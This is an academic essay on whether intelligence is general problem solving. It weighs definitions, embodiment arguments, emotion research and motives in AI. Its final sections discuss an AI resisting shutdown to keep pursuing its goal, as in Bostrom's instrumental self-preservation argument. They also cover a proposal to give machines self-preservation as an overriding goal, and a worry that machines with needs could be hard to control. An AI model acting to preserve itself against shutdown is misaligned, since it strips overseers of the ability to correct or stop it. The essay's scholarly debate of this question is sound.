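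Chollet's formula also has the problem of weights, because somebody has to choose the tasks and assign a value to each. He calls the choice of one range of tasks over another entirely subjective, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles with coloured grids and was the first of the tests now called ARC-AGI. To make comparisons with people fair, it assumes only the knowledge he thinks humans are born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

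### How general is general intelligence?

Both definitions require a system to do well at many tasks. Some critics say that no system can do well at all of them, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. These prove that any two learning or search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight.

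For example, suppose all sixteen possible sequences of four binary digits are equally likely. You see 1, 1, 1 and have to predict the fourth digit. Only 1110 and 1111 are left, and they are still equally likely, so you will be right half the time whether you predict 0 or 1. The same holds whatever the first three digits are, so no method of prediction can beat any other on average.

The theorem depends on the equal weights. Suppose instead that 1111 has half the total weight and the other fifteen sequences share the rest equally. After 1, 1, 1, the next digit will be 1 about 94% of the time, so someone who expects the pattern to continue will do far better than someone who doesn't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the real-world problems we care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in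 preferences of neural networks suit it well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that if the theorems' assumption held in practice, all general learning would be futile, which contradicts experience. Legg and Hutter reply that their environments don't have equal weights, so the theorems don't apply.

These replies correctly show that a learner can do well at many tasks in a structured world, but not that it could do so without assumptions about that world. Chollet takes the need for such assumptions to be the main lesson of the theorems. People learn some things very efficiently because they are born with suitable assumptions, but the same assumptions can make other things hard to learn.

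Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we overlook how bad we are at everything else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is now not particularly difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest of us.

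LeCun had already argued this in public, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

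Hassabis is right to separate the two ideas, but "enough time, memory and data" makes his standard too easy to meet. With no time limit, a crude program that tried every possible rule until one fitted the examples could also learn an enormous range of things. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to explain how a solver can succeed without such a search. Any useful notion of intelligence has to take limits into account, as Goldfeder and colleagues say.

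Their argument about the tiny sliver is much weaker. With only twenty binary inputs, the number of possible yes-or-no functions has more than 300,000 digits. But almost all of these functions have no pattern, so nobody could describe them much more briefly than by listing their answers. Being unable to learn them is no more of a handicap than being unable to memorise a million coin tosses. The argument counts every function equally, which is the same assumption that limits the no-free-lunch theorems.

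The chess example is also weaker evidence than it seems that people are specialised, because it is about how well people play, while generality is about how many kinds of thing they can learn. Someone who speaks eight languages badly has a wider range than someone who speaks one perfectly. Chollet has better evidence. If you show people a few points on a map and ask for the shortest route through them, they quickly find one close to the best. If you ask for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are almost the same, and both have plenty of structure. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

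So human intelligence is specialised, but its range is wide. Chollet points out that people can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, although neither activity guided their evolution. He concludes that generality comes in degrees and is always relative to a range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but ordinary English uses "general" this way, as in "general store", which does not mean a store that sells everything. The thesis that intelligence is general problem solving requires a capacity to reach goals in many kinds of task, and neither the theorems nor the blind spots show that people lack it.

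Goldfeder and colleagues propose a very broad goal. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, as they call it, is the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by the speed of learning. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, and a system that achieved it would be a general problem solver by any ordinary standard. Their more substantial disagreement is about how to build such systems. They expect that, with limited resources, a program devoted to proteins will predict protein structures better than one that also has to fold laundry, and they cite the success of AlphaFold, which is specialised for proteins. That may well be true of how best to use limited resources, but it leaves open whether a single system could learn both.

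### What the g factor shows

Psychologists have also found evidence that human intelligence is general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise these correlations with a single number for each person, and psychologists call the underlying factor g. Legg and Hutter note that scores on standard intelligence tests are stable and predict academic performance well.

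The correlations behind g don't show that people have a single all-purpose problem-solving ability, or that g measures how much of it each person has. Chollet explains why by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could extract a physical g factor. But this would not mean that a very fit person could perform any physical task, or survive on the surface of Venus. Test designers have no reason to include tasks that no human can do, so we can't use mental tests to find the limits that all humans share.

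The g factor is also derived from differences between people, and something that hardly varies among them can't explain much of those differences. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has a working body, has felt hunger and fear, and grew up among other people. Even if all of these were essential to intelligence, the correlations between test scores might look the same. So the g factor is good evidence that many mental abilities go together in people, but almost no evidence of what a machine would need to have them.

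### Where goals come from and how a system learned

Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's makes a body, a motive or a society part of intelligence. Anyone who accepts either definition therefore rejects the constitutive claims, at least about intelligence in that sense. The causal and practical claims could still be true, because neither definition describes what it takes to build or raise a system that would score well.

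In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent's goals come from the environment, which supplies the reward that the agent pursues. They concede that this is artificial, because the outside world doesn't supply rewards. When you burn your hand, for example, the pain comes from your own body's response to the heat. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. But they were wary of putting rewards under the agent's control, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. For their purposes, it was enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment. This simplification is sensible for measuring performance, but it leaves out the part of the mind that critics such as Neisser think matters most.

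They treat emotion, creativity and consciousness the same way. If one of these improves an agent's performance in some environment, the score will reflect it. If it has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. Neisser could accept this and still say that a machine without emotions would never perform as well as a person. That would be a causal claim, and the formula doesn't rule it out.

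Chollet is just as explicit about goals. His formal model assumes that the system is trying to produce skilled behaviour, and he says he does not try to model why. He pays more attention than Legg and Hutter to how a system got its abilities, since its score depends on both what it knew at the start and what it learned later. But he counts only the amount of relevant information, so a fact that a child learns from a teacher counts the same as one she discovers by dropping a cup, if both are equally informative about the task.

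In a footnote, Chollet imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have got her the most candy so far. He says she would be badly educated and would cope poorly with new situations. Children prepare for the future by playing games and picking up knowledge with no apparent use at the time, often out of curiosity. A curious child would score higher under his formula for whatever she learned efficiently, but the formula doesn't explain why she was curious.

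## The case that intelligence depends on a body

Critics who emphasise the body think that a child learns things from dropping cups that no teacher could put into words. Their four main arguments concern skill, the design of robots, the physics of bodies and the meaning of symbols. These arguments support different claims, and only some imply that a machine without a body can't be intelligent.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

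Newell and Simon's programs worked from explicit descriptions and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people mostly do without them. A learner driver begins by following rules slowly and awkwardly, but eventually her driving becomes smooth and flexible. Dreyfus thought her body had acquired a general readiness to respond, which also works in situations the rules didn't cover. He denied that she was still following the same rules unconsciously.

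Dreyfus thought perception was a skill of the same kind. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, and like moisture if you think it is fresh. So you need an expectation about the whole object before you can identify its features, and that expectation has to be loose enough for the details to correct it. He followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in locating such expectations in the body. To learn to feel silk, for example, you have to learn to move your hand in a certain way and to expect certain sensations.

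Dreyfus's best argument is about relevance. Suppose a computer has to predict the winner of a horse race. It may do well using the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, but occasionally something else decides the race. In an example Dreyfus took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a bettor reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, so he bets against what the past results suggest. A computer that looked up everything labelled "horse racing" would miss this, because nobody would have given that label to the fact that people often do badly after a bereavement. If it instead checked every fact about the jockey, it would never finish, and if it skipped some facts to save time, it might skip the one that mattered. Dreyfus thought that people escape this dilemma because they are already involved in a situation, and what bears on their purposes stands out to them.

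He concluded that pattern recognition is a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour rests, which makes the body part of intelligence itself. But he applied this claim only to digital computers running programmed rules, and assumed that someone could in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like ours.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked two of Dreyfus's earlier papers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to declare a procedure impossible because you can't think how it would work. For example, Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not use context to settle the meanings of words, because each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words. Papert replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y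 = 99, since you need y to find x and x to find y, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. Dreyfus had also doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert pointed out that this was a routine question for engineers, and robots have since learned to rally with people.

Papert was right about context. In 1972 Dreyfus still thought further progress in turning speech into text was unlikely, because the same sound can be heard as different speech sounds depending on the expected meaning. Computers now transcribe speech routinely, using context. Papert's reply about relevance is weaker. He compared a well-organised memory to a telephone directory, which nobody has to read all of to find a number. But a directory is ordered for one purpose, and Taylor's bettor needed a fact that nobody had filed with his purpose in mind. Papert also chose to concentrate on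 Dreyfus's claims about how people process information and said much less about bodies.

Dreyfus argued that because explicit rules fail, intelligence needs a body, but language models have shown that these are separate questions. In a language model, each word can affect how the network processes the others, without hand-written rules of relevance or a one-by-one check of labelled facts. If such a network can pick out the facts that matter, Dreyfus was right that programmers could not write relevance down as rules, but wrong that only a body could supply it. Taylor's example also has less to do with bodies than it seems to. The bettor notices the obituary because he wants to win, and he needs no experience of riding to do so. Taylor himself allowed that a city-bred gangster has some grasp of what can go wrong, though someone who has ridden will have a firmer one.

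People with severe motor impairments from birth are another difficulty for Dreyfus. Von Gontard and colleagues tested patients with spinal muscular atrophy, many of whom had never walked, and found that they had normal intelligence. Defenders of AI have also cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, and she had learned about the world largely from books read to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and articulate. Dreyfus replied in the 1992 edition of his book that Madeleine still had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, and that other people could move her around in the world. This is a fair point, but it requires much less of the body than his original argument did. Most of his examples were about skilled movement, and Madeleine had very little of it.

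### Why movement is hard to automate

Dreyfus found it ironic that the computers of his day did well at logic, which philosophers had thought uniquely human, and badly at the pattern recognition that we share with animals. Simon had similarly predicted that flexible central nervous systems would be feasible long before equally flexible machinery for sensing, handling things and moving around. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the point famous in *Mind Children* (1988), and it is now called Moravec's paradox. It is fairly easy to give a computer an adult's skill at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

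Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so we have inherited elaborate machinery for both and use it without noticing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels difficult because we are not very good at it. So we can't reliably judge how much computation a task requires by how hard it feels.

Reaching is more complicated than it feels. Two points can be very close together in space but require very different arm movements to reach. You don't scratch your back by extending the movement you use to scratch your ear. A person learns these differences by living in a body, but the programmers of early robot arms had to calculate them, and the calculations got harder with every joint they added.

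A machine may prove theorems long before it can clear a table, so good reasoning is not enough for everything people do. But the paradox does not show that reasoning depends on movement. Dreyfus thought the "higher" forms of intelligence derive from the "lower" ones, but if that were true of machines as well as people, we would not expect a machine to reason well and move badly. In 1972 he could answer that computers reasoned well only about narrow formal subjects such as chess. That answer becomes less convincing as programs without bodies become competent at more things.

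### Brooks's layered robots

If seeing and moving are the hard part, it makes sense to start with them. Most robot builders of the 1980s divided the work into stages. The robot sensed its surroundings, turned the data into a model of the world, made a plan and carried it out. Every stage had to exist before the robot could do anything at all. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work into complete behaviours instead. The lowest levels of competence in his scheme were:

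- Level 0: avoid contact with objects.
- Level 1: wander around without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by looking for distant places that seem reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.

Four more levels, up to reasoning about how objects behave, were to come on top.

Brooks first built and debugged a full control system for level 0, and then never changed it. The next layer could read level 0's data and sometimes replace them with its own. When the next layer did nothing or was too slow, level 0 carried on as before, so a robot with a faulty wandering layer would still move out of a person's way.

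Each layer consisted of small modules that sent each other messages along wires. They shared no memory, no module was in charge, and messages often got lost. One module in the layer for level 1, called Avoid, steered the robot as it wandered. It worked like this:

1. The robot's sonar detected nearby objects.
2. The system treated each detected point as a force that pushed the robot away. The force fell with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away.
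3. Avoid combined the total push with a pull in the direction that another module, Wander, had chosen.
4. If the resulting force was large enough, Avoid sent a command to move in that direction.

The forces would make the robot veer right if a desk was ahead and to the left. The robot had no symbol for desks and no plan, though an observer might say that it had noticed the desk and planned a way round. Brooks started from the principle that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. His robot wandered around laboratories and machine rooms that nobody had prepared for it.

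Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, generalised from a series of such robots. He described an intelligent system as a set of parallel activities, each connected to the world through its own sensing and acting, with no central system for them to serve. A later history, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as rejecting only the traditional schemes, which keep one objective model of the world for every purpose. Readers often took him to oppose internal models of any kind, although the 1986 design had already included maps.

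Brooks's argument is best read as a causal claim that building complete creatures and adding to them is how to reach intelligence. His robots are good evidence that useful behaviour in a messy environment does not require a central model. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning. Brooks had planned levels for it, but the 1986 robot wandered around and did not yet have the arm he intended for simple tasks. Animals do not clearly support a design with no centre either, because vertebrate brains are partly layered but also contain the basal ganglia, a group of central structures that seem to choose between competing actions.

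*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, which a program can observe and change. A program that deletes the wrong file gets feedback from its environment, just as a robot does when it hits a desk. Experiments with software also cost less and need less expertise than experiments with robots.

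### Bodies that do part of the work

Brooks's robots still computed where to go, but in the late 1980s the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Gravity supplies the energy, and the legs swing forward like pendulums. If the legs have the right lengths, weights and curved feet, the machine keeps a steady gait and recovers from small disturbances.

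In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described robots that used the same principle, with small motors, to walk on level ground. One of them used about as much energy as a person, relative to its weight and the distance it covered. The researchers estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled its joints much more closely, used at least ten times as much.

Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard argued in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006) that the shape and materials of a body do work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. When you pick up a glass, for example, your soft fingertips adapt to its surface, so your brain doesn't have to work out an exact position for each finger.

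This practical claim is well supported for walking and grasping. It also corrects the assumption, common in early AI, that all the cleverness in a movement must come from the controller. But Pfeifer and Bongard also wanted to explain thought. They argued that a moving body creates regular patterns in what it senses, and that these patterns make the world easier to learn about. Passive walkers are no evidence for this causal claim, because they don't learn.

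### The enactive view

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), arguing that a living creature and its world define each other through what the creature does. They called this view enactive because the creature enacts, or brings forth, a world by living in it. They opposed the view that the mind represents a world with fixed features.

Colour was one of their main examples. Animal species differ in how many kinds of colour receptor they have and in what they use colour for, so it makes little sense to say that they all detect the same set of colours more or less well. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't, and the flowers and the bees' vision evolved together. Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on a theory that living things are systems that continually produce their own parts, and that living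 is itself a process of cognition.

This is a very strong claim about what cognition is. On this view, a program without a living body would lack cognition however many problems it solved, because nothing in the world could matter to its survival. The view therefore gives no reason to predict that such a program will fail any particular test, and high scores could not refute it. It conflicts with the definition of intelligence as general problem solving but may not conflict with any forecast about what machines will do.

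Enactivists have a good answer to the case of paralysed people, since they count shifting attention and learning to control a computer by brain signals as activity. However, this makes activity much broader than bodily movement. A program that chooses which page to read next might count as active, unless enactivists also require it to be alive.

### The kitten experiment

Varela and his co-authors cited an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a system of bars transferred its movements to a small carrier that held the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

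The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens avoided the drop, while the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

Hein and colleagues (1970) tested whether being carried had just made the passive kittens reluctant to respond to what they saw. They exposed each kitten to both conditions, with one eye uncovered while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kittens later passed the test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, which a general reluctance would not explain. In another experiment, kittens that were first carried and later allowed to walk learned to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface, but needed more hours than kittens that had walked from the start.

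Twenty-five years after the original experiment, Walk and colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had just been paying less attention. They let some passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to avoid the drop without walking, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

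Held and Hein's result is good evidence that moving helps a kitten learn to guide itself by sight. Walk's result makes it hard to defend the stricter claim that a kitten must walk to learn this, though some smaller movement may still be necessary. Hein later suggested that eye movements might provide an innate link between vision and action, and that all visually guided movement might depend on them. If so, a child who can't crawl but can look around may still make the movements needed for this learning. None of these experiments tested reasoning, and the passive kittens all had bodies, so the results can't show that a body is part of intelligence.

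### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in other Chinese words would go from one string of marks to the next and never find out what any of them meant. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. More definitions won't help, because they consist of more symbols. At least some symbols need grounding, a connection to something outside the symbol system that gives them meaning.

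He proposed that the senses could provide it. A system would learn to pick out horses and stripes from what its sensors detect, and attach a name to each. It could then understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", even if it had never seen one.

This is a constitutive claim about meaning, since it says what a symbol needs to mean anything. A body matters here only as a way to meet that requirement, and Harnad's example doesn't require much of one. A fixed camera might be enough to ground "horse" and "stripes", though probably not "heavy" or "slippery". The zebra example also shows that most words could get their meaning from other words once a system has grounded a basic vocabulary.

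### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the need for grounding and reject the need for a body. They argue roughly as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. None of these abilities requires a body.
3. All of them except prediction require grounding.
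4. Therefore intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

The conclusion about bodies follows from the first two steps, as long as a single system without a body could have all four abilities at once. The conclusion about grounding does not follow, because the first step is only that the four abilities are enough for intelligence, and intelligence might be possible without them. Similarly, a passport is enough to prove your age and must have a photograph, but you can also prove your age with a birth certificate, which has none.

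Ma and Narayanan try to close the gap by pointing out that prediction alone satisfies none of the five established definitions of intelligence they examine. This rules out prediction but no other alternative to their list. A big enough table of prepared answers would satisfy one of the five, Legg and Hutter's, without understanding causes or learning anything.

They also use "prediction" in two ways. They say prediction needs no grounding because language models predict text so well. But when they argue that the four abilities satisfy the five definitions, they mean predicting the results of actions. By their own account, an agent learns what its actions cause through grounded feedback from an environment, so this kind of prediction seems to need grounding too.

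The conclusion about bodies is valid, but it depends heavily on the definitions. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in an environment, with or without a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, which is far less than Dreyfus or the enactivists had in mind. They treat emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human properties that intelligence does not require. To the objection about physical intuition, they reply that an agent in a digital environment doesn't need any. Dreyfus could reject the first step of the argument because its list of what intelligence requires doesn't include a sense of relevance. An enactivist could reject it because motivation, as defined here, requires only ranking some states above others, which is not the same as caring about them. Ma and Narayanan admit that other definitions could lead to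 other conclusions.

Ma and Narayanan also set a rather loose standard for grounding. An agent that works with files can tie the word "folder" to actual folders, but to ground "horse" it needs pictures of horses or text by people who have seen them. Researchers disagree about whether text alone could be enough, and Ma and Narayanan leave the question open because they think their argument works either way. But if text is enough, language models already have this grounding, and requiring it excludes very little.

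Their thought experiment is more persuasive than their definitions. They imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep notes in files and write its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model sells code fixes and small pieces of software, tracks which work pays best and does more of it. If a system could do this across a wide range of goals, it would be hard to deny that it was intelligent just because it had no body. Tests would have to show whether real systems can do this, and a success would not show that they could have learned to do it without text from people with bodies.

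The practical claim holds even in this example. The imagined agent needs a human helper to transfer money and get past websites that block bots, though the helper contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan also concede that having a body may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition.

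## The case that intelligence depends on needs and motives

In Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, a person tells the language model to earn money. The model has to work out how to do this, but not whether it is worth doing. People also chose every problem that the General Problem Solver worked on. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to decide for themselves what to work on. Bruiger (2021) points out in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that finding a problem worth solving is a different skill from solving it.

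Some critics think this shows that a problem solver needs extra machinery, which engineers could add, to manage its motives. Others think that only a being with something to lose has motives at all, so extra machinery would not help.

### Simon's reply to Neisser

Simon answered Neisser's complaints about motives and emotion with a design for a system that does roughly one thing at a time but still meets many needs.

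Goals are held in a queue. If you get hungry while writing a letter, you can usually finish the letter before you eat. This works only if meeting all your needs takes a small part of your time and you get hungry long before you starve.

One action may also have to meet several criteria. Simon's example was a gentleman who wants a dinner of cooked beef, obtained legally, and wants to eat it with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to call one of these criteria the goal and the rest side conditions. Chess programs of the time already chose moves by several criteria, including the safety of their pieces and control of the centre.

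The system also has to know when to stop. Simon listed four ways in which work on a subgoal can end:

- Success: the system achieves the subgoal, for example by proving a theorem.
- Satisficing: it finds something good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: it runs out of time, and perhaps takes the best option so far.
- Discouragement: it has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

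A system that deals with its goals in a queue could respond too late to an oncoming car. Simon therefore added a process that checks for urgent needs almost continuously and can interrupt whatever the system is doing. A loud noise, extreme thirst or an alarming memory might trigger an interruption. Simon gave this role to emotion. Fear, for example, stops your current plan and starts another, such as jumping out of the way.

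The theory explains why people get less emotional about things as those things become familiar. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled cyclist can ride and talk with few interruptions. The theory also explains why dealing with other people is so emotional, since they are the most active part of our environment and often do things we don't expect.

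Simon's design is a good answer to the charge that programs must be single-minded, but it explains only part of emotion. He mostly ignored bodily arousal and feelings, and admitted that his theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion of listening to music. He left growth and development, the other item on Neisser's list, to another paper. His design also explains how a system's goals compete but not why it has them, so anyone who built such a machine would still have to choose its drives and decide how urgent each one was.

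### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

In Simon's account, emotions interrupt reasoning, but the neurologist Antonio Damasio thought that they also help people reason well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he proposed that when you consider an option, you partly re-experience the emotions you have learned to associate with its likely results. He called these reactions somatic markers, because they are changes in the body or the brain's representation of such changes. A bad feeling about an option works as an alarm, and a good one as an incentive.

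Damasio wanted to explain why patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, made very bad personal and social decisions. Their intellect was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired. He and his colleagues at the University of Iowa devised a card game to measure this poor decision-making. The player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks.

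| | Two bad decks | Two good decks |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Players don't know in advance which cards carry losses, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested ten healthy people and six patients in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the players knew and felt about it. They also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. They reported that healthy players began to show arousal before choosing from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were which. On average, they had a hunch by about card 50 and understood the game by about card 80. The patients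 showed no such arousal before bad choices and kept choosing the bad decks, even after some of them had worked out which decks were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked 20 students those questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire about each deck. The original questions gave much the same results as before. When first asked, after 20 cards, most players given the questionnaire could already identify one of the decks that had paid best so far. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choice, and players knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it.

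Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may just have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look good at first. One of them pays $100 nine times before its first loss of $1,250, so a player who sticks to it is $900 ahead after nine cards and $250 behind after ten. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing the order of the cards to remove the early advantage, and patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. This is a problem for Damasio's explanation, because patients without emotional guidance should have had trouble with the new order too.

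In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their central claim was that knowledge is not enough without an emotional signal, not that the guidance is unconscious. They would therefore expect a patient to know which deck is bad and keep choosing it. They added that abandoning a choice that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, which they took to be emotional. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions, so the signal need not travel through the body. They also reported that at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were good. Conscious knowledge could therefore have produced the arousal.

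Maia and McClelland made the stronger case, although they did not measure arousal or claim to have refuted the hypothesis. According to Duplessis (2025), a 2019 meta-analysis found that arousal before a choice has a small to moderate influence on decisions in the game. But a player who has worked out that a deck is dangerous may both sweat and avoid it, so the association alone can't establish that the body guides the choice.

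The patients matter more to the definition of intelligence than the dispute about sweating does. Intelligence can largely survive the loss of normal emotional reactions if it is what standard tests measure, but not if it includes running your own life sensibly. Even under the broader definition, the reactions don't always help. Bechara and colleagues note that these patients make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. A machine might also get the benefit of these reactions without a body. Many learning programs store a numerical estimate of how well each option has turned out and favour options with higher estimates, which is much of what Damasio thought somatic markers do.

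### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, objected that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't say whose goals they mean. They thought an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should make preserving itself its overriding goal. They proposed machines with something like homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within survivable limits. Such a machine would have an equivalent of feelings that tracked how well it was doing. Man and Damasio expected this to help it work in a wider range of environments.

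Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version in software. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and made the digits affect its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 5 to 9 raised the rate and the digits 0 to 4 lowered it. After every 100 images, the program did the following:

1. It classified the current digit, and so predicted whether that digit would raise or lower the learning rate.
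2. It simulated training on the 100 most recent images, once at the changed rate and once at the present rate.
3. It adopted the changed rate only if that simulation labelled more of the images correctly.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero, for example, counted as a nine. Without any swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the network that adjusted its rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network did little better than chance, while the other kept improving.

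This shows that adjusting the learning rate can help when the rules keep changing, but not that having something to lose helps. In the published pseudocode, the rate changes in whatever direction the network predicted, even if it misread the digit. So a misreading doesn't cause the harm that was supposed to give the network a stake in being right. A program that regularly tried both a higher and a lower rate might do even better, because it wouldn't have to wait for a suitable digit. Man and colleagues compared their network only with networks whose learning rate stayed constant or changed randomly. They acknowledge not testing it against Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically.

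Bruiger makes a more philosophical argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Things matter to a system only if they have consequences for its own well-being or that of its kind.
2. Only a system that maintains itself and could fail to do so, as living things do, has a well-being of its own.
3. Present AI programs are not such systems.
4. Therefore nothing matters to them, and the intelligence they display belongs to the people who make or use them.

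An animal will work for food because it gets hungry, but a program has no prior need that a reward could satisfy. Bruiger suspects that a fully general intelligence with no goals of its own may be a contradiction in terms. But he doesn't recommend building machines with needs, because they would serve their own interests and might be hard to control.

The first step is the weakest. A mathematician may care about a theorem that will never help anybody live longer, and hunger strikers risk death for a cause. Bruiger could reply that such concerns grew out of the needs of living bodies. That may be true, but it would explain how people came to care about things, not what caring is. His biological standard of intelligence also has the problem Burck noticed in 1964, since Bruiger accepts that everything alive meets it.

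Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing world, so an equally demanding goal in a digital environment could require as much intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that only the struggle to survive could produce intelligence. It doesn't answer the claim that nothing matters to the agent, but anyone who makes that claim still has to explain which tasks the agent would fail as a result. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1982) made a similar complaint about people who say that computers can't do something because they have no feelings. He suggested replacing that reason with "all they can do is execute incredibly intricate processes". The conclusion then seems much less convincing, even though the facts about computers haven't changed.

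### Intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

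Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for almost any goal. He also argued that an intelligent agent would have a reason to preserve itself whatever its goal was, because a machine that makes paperclips, for example, can't make more once it is switched off. Man and Damasio want to build in self-preservation as a foundation for intelligence, but if Bostrom is right, a sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue it anyway as a means to its goal.

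Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that general intelligence involves more than finding means to ends. People can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and a machine that could do this might give up the goal of making paperclips. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's definition. But being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee that you will abandon it, because you have to judge it by something you already value. An agent that valued only paperclips could examine its goal carefully and find no reason to change it.

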